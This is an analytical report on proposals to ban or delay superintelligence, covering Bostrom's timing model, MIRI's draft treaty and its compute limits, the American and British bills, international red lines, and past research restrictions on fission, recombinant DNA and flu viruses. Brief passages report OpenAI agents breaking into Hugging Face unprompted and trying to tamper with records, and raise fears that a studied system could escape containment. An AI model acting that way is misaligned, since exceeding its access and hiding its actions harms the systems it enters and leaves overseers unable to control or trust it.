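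Counting future generations greatly changes how long it makes sense to delay superintelligence. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-time danger of launching it against the continuing danger of extinction from other causes. Under this model, the world should wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch from another year of safety work exceeds that year's chance of extinction from other causes. If that extinction risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 22 years, when the launch risk has fallen below 1%. Binder still found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

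The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also criticises the paper for ignoring what living people want. He writes in *Full speed ahead!* that he thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of a catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he does not require everyone's agreement because that would amount to a complete ban. This resembles the demand for public support in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

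Bostrom acknowledges that his model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is limited. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though he thinks it could be one part of a better one. Another participant replied that ordinary people also care about what happens after they die. That is a good reply, because a parent's wish for grandchildren is an interest of someone now alive.

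The benefits argument still has force if future people count, because real people would almost certainly die during a delay. How strongly it counts against a particular ban depends on how much medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people came to expect a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. A ban that left biologists free to use specialised AI would therefore do much less harm than one that stopped progress in medicine.

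### Discoveries nobody planned

Scientists often defend research by arguing that nobody knows where it will lead. Kitcher gives the standard examples: abstract work on computation led to word processors and the internet, and breeding experiments on fruit flies led to medical genetics. Even research on weapons has had unexpected benefits. The magazine New Humanist described in 2022 how work on mustard gas, a First World War weapon, led to one of the first chemotherapy drugs.

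The unpredictability of research is a good argument for funding work that has no obvious use, but a poor one for ignoring a known danger. The philosopher Heather Douglas, interviewed by New Humanist, points out that doctors didn't need chemical warfare to discover chemotherapy. Unpredictability also means that nobody can promise research will be harmless. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert contributed to the reaction. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people.

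*Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, which discusses experiments that make viruses more dangerous, argues that preventing a pandemic matters more than knowledge for its own sake. It says funders should ask whether a safer experiment could answer an equally valuable question. Similarly, before training a larger model, an AI developer could ask whether a smaller or more specialised one would be enough.

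Restrictions can also hinder neighbouring fields. Victor answers that strict rules on smallpox would hardly slow theoretical physics, and that American biomedicine has thrived under increasing regulation. But biologists, physicists and engineers all use AI, so restricting it could affect other sciences more than restricting smallpox research would. A rule about the most powerful general systems would affect these fields much less than a rule about all machine learning.

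### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some researchers think they can't learn how to make superintelligence safe without studying something close to it. Bostrom calls the safety progress he expects from this a "safety windfall". Until such a system exists, researchers can only study weaker models and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities to speed up the research. He imagines very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a return to roughly the earlier pace.

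If he is right, a pause does the most good after developers have built the system but before they put it into general use. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up development first to reach the productive stage sooner. The windfall is an assumption of the model, though, and he has no data on its size.

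Supporters of a ban reply that safety researchers already have plenty to study. Nobody can yet fully explain today's models or test them reliably, and the draft treaty would let researchers keep working on them. (Safety work and capability work overlap, which makes such an exemption hard to write.)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) helps show what the two sides disagree about. It describes a laboratory that can spend an extra month on safety before making its system more capable. The month is worthwhile if it reduces the danger of later development by more than the danger the laboratory faces while it waits. Some of what researchers learn from a weaker system won't apply to a stronger one. If most of the lessons carry over, a long pause is useful, but if almost none do, researchers will soon run out of useful work.

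Nobody knows how much of the safety research on existing models will carry over to superintelligence. But existing models have enough unsolved problems to suggest that researchers have several years of useful work available now, so the argument that they need more advanced systems to study gives little reason to oppose a moratorium of that length. The argument is stronger against a permanent ban, because researchers might never get the evidence they need to show that superintelligence is safe. The 2025 statement would keep its ban in place until there is scientific consensus on safety, so the ban could become permanent by accident if it prevents researchers from gathering that evidence.

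Bostrom's plan also requires a system that is strong enough for researchers to learn something new from it but weak enough to contain. MIRI fears that the first system worth studying would be the first that could escape. The break-in at Hugging Face gives that fear some support, although better isolation might have prevented it. The break-in is a reason to make developers prove that their containment works before they try to learn from such a system.

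### The power to stop research

To stop AI research, a government has to find out who is doing it. It may need to inspect data centres, question scientists and read unpublished work. Officials could use the same powers against critics or commercial rivals.

Scientists may also stop more work than a law requires. In 1996 Congress barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". According to New Humanist, the agency took this to rule out all research on gun violence until Congress clarified the law in 2018. Douglas concludes that a ban must be explicit, precise and open to challenge. A law against research "towards superintelligence" that did not define the term would fail her test, because a cautious university could take it to cover almost any work on AI.

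Bostrom lists other ways a halt could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI into secret programmes with less public oversight and make a coup easier. Enforcing a worldwide ban might push the world towards totalitarian rule. A temporary halt might never end, because the people in charge at each deadline could have their own reasons to extend it. He thinks an international prohibition is more likely to become permanent than a halt by a single company, because the company's halt would end when a competitor caught up.

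A ban could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train better ones, new competitors would struggle to challenge them. But these companies would hardly welcome a ban, because they would lose the product many of their investors are counting on. Licensing probably carries a greater risk of favouritism, because a licensing office decides which companies may continue, while a ban on superintelligence applies to all of them.

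Supporters of prohibition answer that the race to build superintelligence threatens freedom more than a ban would. Scher and colleagues describe developers who fear a catastrophe as stuck in a "collective action problem", in which a company that stops alone only falls behind its competitors. The usual remedy is an authority that binds everyone. Because frontier training needs so many specialised chips, inspectors could enforce a ban by looking for the chips, without investigating ordinary people.

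This is a reasonable answer for data centres. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private chemical plants since 1997 without censoring chemical research. It is a weaker defence of limits on algorithms, because enforcing those would require a government to monitor people's ideas, which it doesn't need to do to count chips. If supporters are right that limits on chips will eventually fail without limits on algorithms, the choice is between restricting some research now and much wider surveillance later, and people in countries with weak courts have reason to fear both.

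Some safeguards would reduce the danger without removing it. Legislators could define the forbidden act narrowly, let courts review the inspectors' decisions, and make the ban lapse unless they vote to renew it. An expiry date would also address Bostrom's worry that a temporary halt might never end. But it would weaken the protection the ban's supporters want, because a legislature could let the ban expire before anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe.

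### Which limits each argument opposes

Only the benefits argument can count against even a short delay in building superintelligence, and it does so if the risk is already low or safety research is making almost no difference. At higher risks it supports a delay of some years, and counting future generations makes the delay longer. It counts against a permanent ban unless the risk stays extremely high or other medical advances remove most of the benefit.

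Mill's argument is a case against almost any limit on discussing AI, even a brief one. But it allows limits on dangerous acts, so it does little to defend switching on a system that might kill everybody. Free-speech law makes a similar distinction, though American courts have not had to apply it to a ban on superintelligence.

Taken literally, the argument that research is unpredictable would count against every restriction on science, but it can't support that conclusion because unpredictability applies to harms as much as to benefits. The need to study capable systems is a better argument, mainly against a ban that comes too early or never ends. The fear of a research police applies most to broad bans that cover universities and private computers. It hardly applies to a public rule, with an expiry date, about what companies may do in their largest data centres.

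## What exactly would be forbidden

Even a narrow rule about the largest data centres has to state what companies may not do in them. That is hard for superintelligence because the term describes a finished system. An inspector could recognise such a system only after somebody had built it, and by then it might be too late to enforce the rule. A ban has to forbid some earlier step, such as a training run or an experiment, but developers take most of the same steps when they build harmless AI.

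MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has this problem too. It defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No prosecutor could prove that a system had this ability without letting it make the attempt. Scher and colleagues therefore include a legal presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a court would need to know only how large the training run was.

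### Four ways to draw the line

The most direct approach is to ban any system with certain dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers without human help. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a limit of this kind, but settled for one on training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A developer can still use a capability limit to decide when to stop, if the dangerous skill appears gradually enough for tests during training to catch it.

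A developer can calculate training compute in advance, and an inspector can check it. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a large weather-forecasting model may be harmless while a smaller model trained with better methods may be dangerous.

Limits on particular kinds of research can cover those better methods. Such limits require officials to guess where an idea will lead, and in the United States they would face the strongest free-speech objections.

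A rule can also forbid specific conduct, such as letting an AI agent redesign its successor without a person's approval. Courts are used to deciding what somebody did, which is easier than deciding what a machine might do. But a developer may achieve the same result by a method the rule doesn't cover.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty relies mainly on compute.

| Training run | What the treaty requires |
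| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned without a special exemption |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned without a special exemption |

The upper limit is at most about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of that year. People could keep using these models, since many developers had published the weights, which nobody could recall, but heavy retraining would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect. They describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

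A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to show the treaty's technical body all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, even if the developer were a university in Brazil. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as training self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

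The treaty also limits unmonitored hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips made for AI work, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. At an optimistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so someone could reach the treaty's lower limit in secret fairly easily. Reaching the upper limit of 10^24 would take about two years.

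### The research it would restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

1. Training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose models, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to build them.
2. Ways to spread training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits.
3. Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

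Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

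Scher and colleagues include research in their proposed treaty because better algorithms would otherwise undo its limits on compute. People learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. More efficient chips would use less electricity, making a data centre easier to hide. The treaty could also extend to approaches other than machine learning, such as imitating the structure of the brain, because a method that needed few chips would get around the compute limits.

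They hope that the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic for chips, since manufacturers make phone chips with some of the same processes. The scope within AI is also unclear. The article restricts methods that "dramatically" reduce the compute required, but according to the commentary, the prohibition would need to cover *all* research that might make training more efficient. A cautious university would probably follow the broader version.

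The definition of restricted research could also change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change it immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Rules for a fast-moving technology need some way to change, but a scientist in Canada could find their work prohibited overnight by a decision in which Canada had no vote.

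### Why a fixed compute limit gets looser

Suppose governments ban training above 10^24 FLOP and never change the limit. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After one year, the largest legal run would produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the ban began. After two years, the figure would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

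Chan and colleagues cite a faster recent rate, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a roughly 6.3-fold gain per year.

| Years after the limit takes effect | What a legal run is worth if efficiency triples yearly | What it is worth if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
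| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

A legal run would match a 10^26 FLOP run, about the size of the largest in 2025, after 4.2 years at the slower rate or two and a half at the faster one. Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but after 4.2 years at the slower rate it would have to be 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips can reach in a week. The compute limit can therefore delay dangerous systems for some years, but not indefinitely unless algorithmic progress also slows.

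The example probably overstates how fast small training runs would catch up, because some improvements help large runs much more. A successful ban on research would also slow the catch-up. But a limit on training doesn't cover the compute a model uses when it runs, and developers have found that letting a model reason for longer can make it considerably more capable.

### Red lines from Beijing to the United Nations

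In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
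- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

These lines are more specific than a ban on superintelligence, and some concern abilities that existing systems may already have. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and tried to tamper with the records. Whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as "serious", which the scientists did not specify.

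The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, left the choice of lines to governments. It gave examples, such as barring AI from commanding nuclear weapons, and asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. At the end of November, a month before that deadline, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on countries to "draw a line in the sand", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His line is that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed four guardrails, including openness about risks and checks by independent experts, but none would prohibit building any specific system.

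### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in their bill before introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September 2026, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably fit that description, so the bill might have banned products that millions of people already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, the definition covered AI that exceeds humans in *most* domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Exceeding humans in most domains is still a lower bar than outperforming everyone at essentially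 everything.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The pause would matter more in the short term because it would stop work that companies are doing now. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it after Democrats take control in January 2027.

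The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a British bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Unlike the American bill, the British one doesn't compare AI with human intelligence.

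ControlAI deals with the timing problem by also regulating "precursors". Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, why. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills in their models: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately improving one of these skills could count as helping to develop superintelligence, which would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Working to automate AI research would carry the same maximum sentence. After a conviction, a court would normally order that the model's weights, the code and the research records be destroyed.

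Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says a ban on superintelligence is not a ban on AI in general, which he considers vital for defence. But the draft binds the state as well as companies, and it restricts skills that defence ministries may want, including carrying out cyberattacks and designing armed drones without meaningful human control.

The government has declined to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament had asked Burnham to back it, but officials replied that a ban was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that officials were considering narrower measures on national security risks. Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The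 Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress much further, since bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

| Text | What it would forbid | Main kind of line | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Five abilities or kinds of behaviour | Capability and conduct | None |
| Global Call, 2025 | Whatever governments agree on | Undecided | None |
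| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and four kinds of research | Compute and research | Proposal |
| UK bill, 2026 | Systems that could overpower the state, and work towards them | Capability and research | Before Parliament, without government support |
| US bill, 2026 | Systems that exceed humans in most domains or could disempower humanity | Capability, with a pause on advanced AI | Introduced, lapses in January 2027 |

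### A paper on cheaper training

A university team might find a way to train any model with 10% less compute. Under the draft treaty, this hardly looks "dramatic". But 11 such improvements would cut the compute needed to less than a third of the original amount, which is a year of average progress. If regulators allow each paper, they lose control of the combined gain, but forbidding them all would also stop work that would help a hospital train a small diagnostic model more cheaply.

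The British draft does not mention cheaper training. A minister could, with Parliament's approval, add it to the forbidden objectives if it would make superintelligence significantly more feasible. The team could also be prosecuted under the existing text if a court decided that it had recklessly ignored a substantial risk of helping someone build superintelligence. A researcher with a 10% improvement probably couldn't predict what a court would decide.

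### Interpretability and other safety research

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is easier to permit. It mostly examines existing models, and none of the treaty's four categories mentions it. But understanding how a model works can give researchers ideas for building a better one. In 2022, Stanford researchers designing an alternative to the transformer tested their ideas on tasks inspired by interpretability work. Under the treaty, scientists who accidentally discovered something like this would report it through a secure channel instead of publishing it.

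Other safety research overlaps even more with work on capabilities. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. They wanted a way to teach goals that are hard to write as rules. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race.

Most ways of making a model safer are training methods. Under the treaty, alignment researchers could try new ones without approval only in runs below 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. For larger runs, the technical body would first have to add the method to its approved list. The treaty could therefore slow the research that would justify ending it, unless the technical body approved safety methods quickly.

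The British draft is harsher on researchers who deliberately make models dangerous to study them. For example, a safety team might train a model to hack as well as possible to learn what a criminal could do with it. That could be an offence, because the draft rules out the defences that the researchers had good intentions or that the work was part of other research. When judging recklessness, the court could give a developer extra credit for trying not to build a superintelligent system, but not for containing one. A licence for approved safety laboratories would fix much of this, though companies would then have a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

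### Agents that improve other models

The British draft forbids work on automating AI research only when the AI would act with "material autonomy". An AI does so when it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so whether the company would be breaking the law would depend on what its staff approved and when. The Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement also depends on human approval.

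A court can check whether a manager approved a plan, but a manager can approve a plan without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues propose a stricter standard for decisions about frontier AI. The person responsible would have to show that they could explain the case for going ahead, predict how the system would behave and challenge the assumptions. They would also have to record what they did not understand. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers. A rule that counted only informed approval would be harder to evade, but it would slow research to the speed at which people can follow it, which supporters of pacing might consider an advantage.

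MIRI's draft has a different weakness. It would let data centres keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests this assumption is out of date. If existing models could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and inspectors would need to know what millions of users were asking models to do.

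### A superhuman mathematician

The draft treaty would probably allow a system that outperforms every mathematician but can do nothing else, because it would count as a specific application. The technical body could also exempt it from the compute limits if necessary. But Claude, which mathematicians already use for research, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and essays. A company that wanted a better AI mathematician would probably start by building a better general model, which the treaty would forbid.

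A system trained only on mathematics might raise concerns, because mathematical skill can carry over to programming and codebreaking. The British draft would require developers to manage abilities that are likely to improve one of the four restricted skills indirectly. A regulator could test whether the mathematics system had also become better at hacking, without trying to decide whether mathematics is dangerous in general. A limit on capabilities works better here than a limit on compute, provided the tests are reliable.

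### When scientists would count as agreeing

The US bill would make the ban permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence allows the prohibition to end only if there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, but it does not define either condition.

Someone would have to decide which scientists count. AI researchers know the technology best, but many work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. A panel could include people whose funding doesn't depend on building superintelligence, such as specialists in computer security and the safety of dangerous machinery. The panel would also need a standard. If it required unanimity, one stubborn member could keep the ban in place forever. One alternative is to require that nine in ten members put the chance of a catastrophe below 1%. AI researchers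 are far from that now. About half of those in the latest large survey gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance.

Agreement on a number would still be weak evidence if everyone were guessing. Scher and colleagues suggest better conditions, such as alignment researchers having solved related problems for years and agreeing on which methods work. They also suggest controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. These conditions are easier to check than a general feeling of confidence. They also fit the statement's wording, which requires that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, so a method that works in a careful laboratory isn't enough if other laboratories can ignore it.

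A panel could follow Barrett and colleagues in requiring a written safety argument that compares its conclusions with outside evidence and explains any disagreements. Unlike a petition, this would let the public see whether a dissenting scientist had found a flaw or simply distrusted AI companies.

### Whose buy-in

Public buy-in could mean a favourable opinion poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum. Polls are the weakest of these, because answers depend on the wording and people can change their minds within weeks. Ireland used a more demanding process before lifting its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair heard from experts and campaigners, then recommended a change. About two-thirds of voters approved it in a 2018 referendum. A similar process would give people time to learn what superintelligence is before deciding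 whether they want it.

But Ireland was deciding only for itself, while a superintelligent system built in one country could kill people in every country. Under MIRI's draft, governments would decide through an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Those two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, and the draft does not require either to ask its own citizens. A worldwide referendum is hardly practical, and many governments would not hold a fair one. A more realistic rule might require approval from national parliaments representing most of the world's people, but it would give little voice to people whose parliaments have no real power.

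The statement also doesn't specify what should happen if support disappears after the ban ends. A government can reinstate the ban, but it may not be able to switch off a superintelligent system that people no longer want. Support would therefore have to come before development and be strong enough to last through some bad news, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority.

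## What happened when other research was restricted

Biologists have tried a rule much like the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on genome editing said it would be irresponsible to create a child from an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later a Chinese researcher announced that he had done it. Scientists and governments have also restricted work on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses and mirror life, with very different results.

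### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, feared nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to build one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a 1935 letter in which Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would never work. They were right about the methods he had in mind at the time.

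News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume it would happen.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a competing group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Fermi accepted a majority decision to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers back.

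On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf sent a definite plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so they could prove who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington agreed to join, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting it could work.

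Joliot refused a week later. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. His team also needed to publish first to win funding for nuclear power research. The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. Weart, who had the participants' papers and recollections, traces it partly to an American news service that had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, which led the French to think the secret was already out.

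Joliot had never joined the agreement, and the others abandoned it when he refused to join. In April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. He withheld a paper of his own in February 1940 and later persuaded several colleagues to do the same. When he asked the government's uranium committee to help, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. That June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the sensitive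 ones to a few researchers and promised their authors credit later.

American physicists stopped publishing on fission within weeks. Smyth reports that the arrangement was purely voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945. By then nearly all the relevant physicists were working for the government. The government published Smyth's history that August, days after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

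Keeping fission research secret may have done some good. Fermi had measured how carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would suit a reactor, and Columbia kept the result secret. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the German project was also short of money and might have failed anyway. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

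The physicists restricted only what they published. They never stopped the research, and Szilard himself was pressing Washington to pay for more of it.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, told a summer school in Sicily about his plans to join DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling that about eighty people drank beer and argued over the hazards until midnight.

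In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They advised caution, but not a halt, for other experiments with animal DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and therefore had the most to lose.

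The letter also called for a conference, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. About 150 people came, nearly all of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. *Trust in Science* describes the outcome as a refinement and partial lifting of the original ban.

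The halt lasted about seven months, and no violation has come to light. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued detailed rules based on the Asilomar scheme. Those rules met more resistance. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. By then there was growing evidence that the work was safer than people had feared. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments from them.

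The scientists at Asilomar had settled the matter largely among themselves. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, asks how representative the meeting was. He notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and would have helped the others think about deliberate misuse. Residents near the laboratories had no say either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, until a panel of local citizens had reviewed them.

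### Altered flu viruses

One of the microbiologists Kempner interviewed said everyone in the field knows not to make a more virulent pathogen. In 2011 two research teams came close to doing so. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The teams altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu.

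*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that a board of advisers to the US government first recommended that journals publish the two papers without certain details. In March 2012 the board voted for publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on such research.

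In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause ended up lasting a year, until several countries had new rules or were close to having them.

The US government intervened more forcefully in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. One had shipped live anthrax by mistake, and another had found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The moratorium, which officials called a pause, would last until the government adopted a new policy. Scientists publicly disagreed about it. One group wanted no new pandemic pathogens created until someone had measured the risks. Another, which included the leaders of the 2011 experiments, replied that the work was safe and essential.

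The health department ended the funding halt for its own grants in December 2017 by setting up a special review. To win approval, researchers were supposed to show that no safer method would answer the same question and that the benefits justified the risk. The pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, a requirement Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never otherwise exist, studying it protects nobody, and it can only cause an outbreak by escaping from the research.

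Superintelligence would fail that test if nobody else were likely to build it. But the 2017 wording also allowed for pathogens that do not evolve naturally. AI companies make the equivalent argument when they say that a less careful rival would build the system anyway.

Some virologists objected that they couldn't "reasonably anticipate" an experiment's results, since finding out was the reason for doing it. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun. Regulators of AI face the same objection, and Epstein's answer applies there too, though virologists can at least reason from related viruses.

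In seven years the review considered only four proposals. It approved two with changes, approved one only in part and rejected the other. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either they misunderstood the definition or most of the work was not being reviewed. Even senior officials disagreed about what the rules covered. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether the NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review.

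President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices from that May and June about suspending or ending grants. The full policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for work that could make a biological agent more dangerous and cause serious harm to society. An independent board must review borderline projects. A scientist whose work unexpectedly crosses the line must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition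 of such research.

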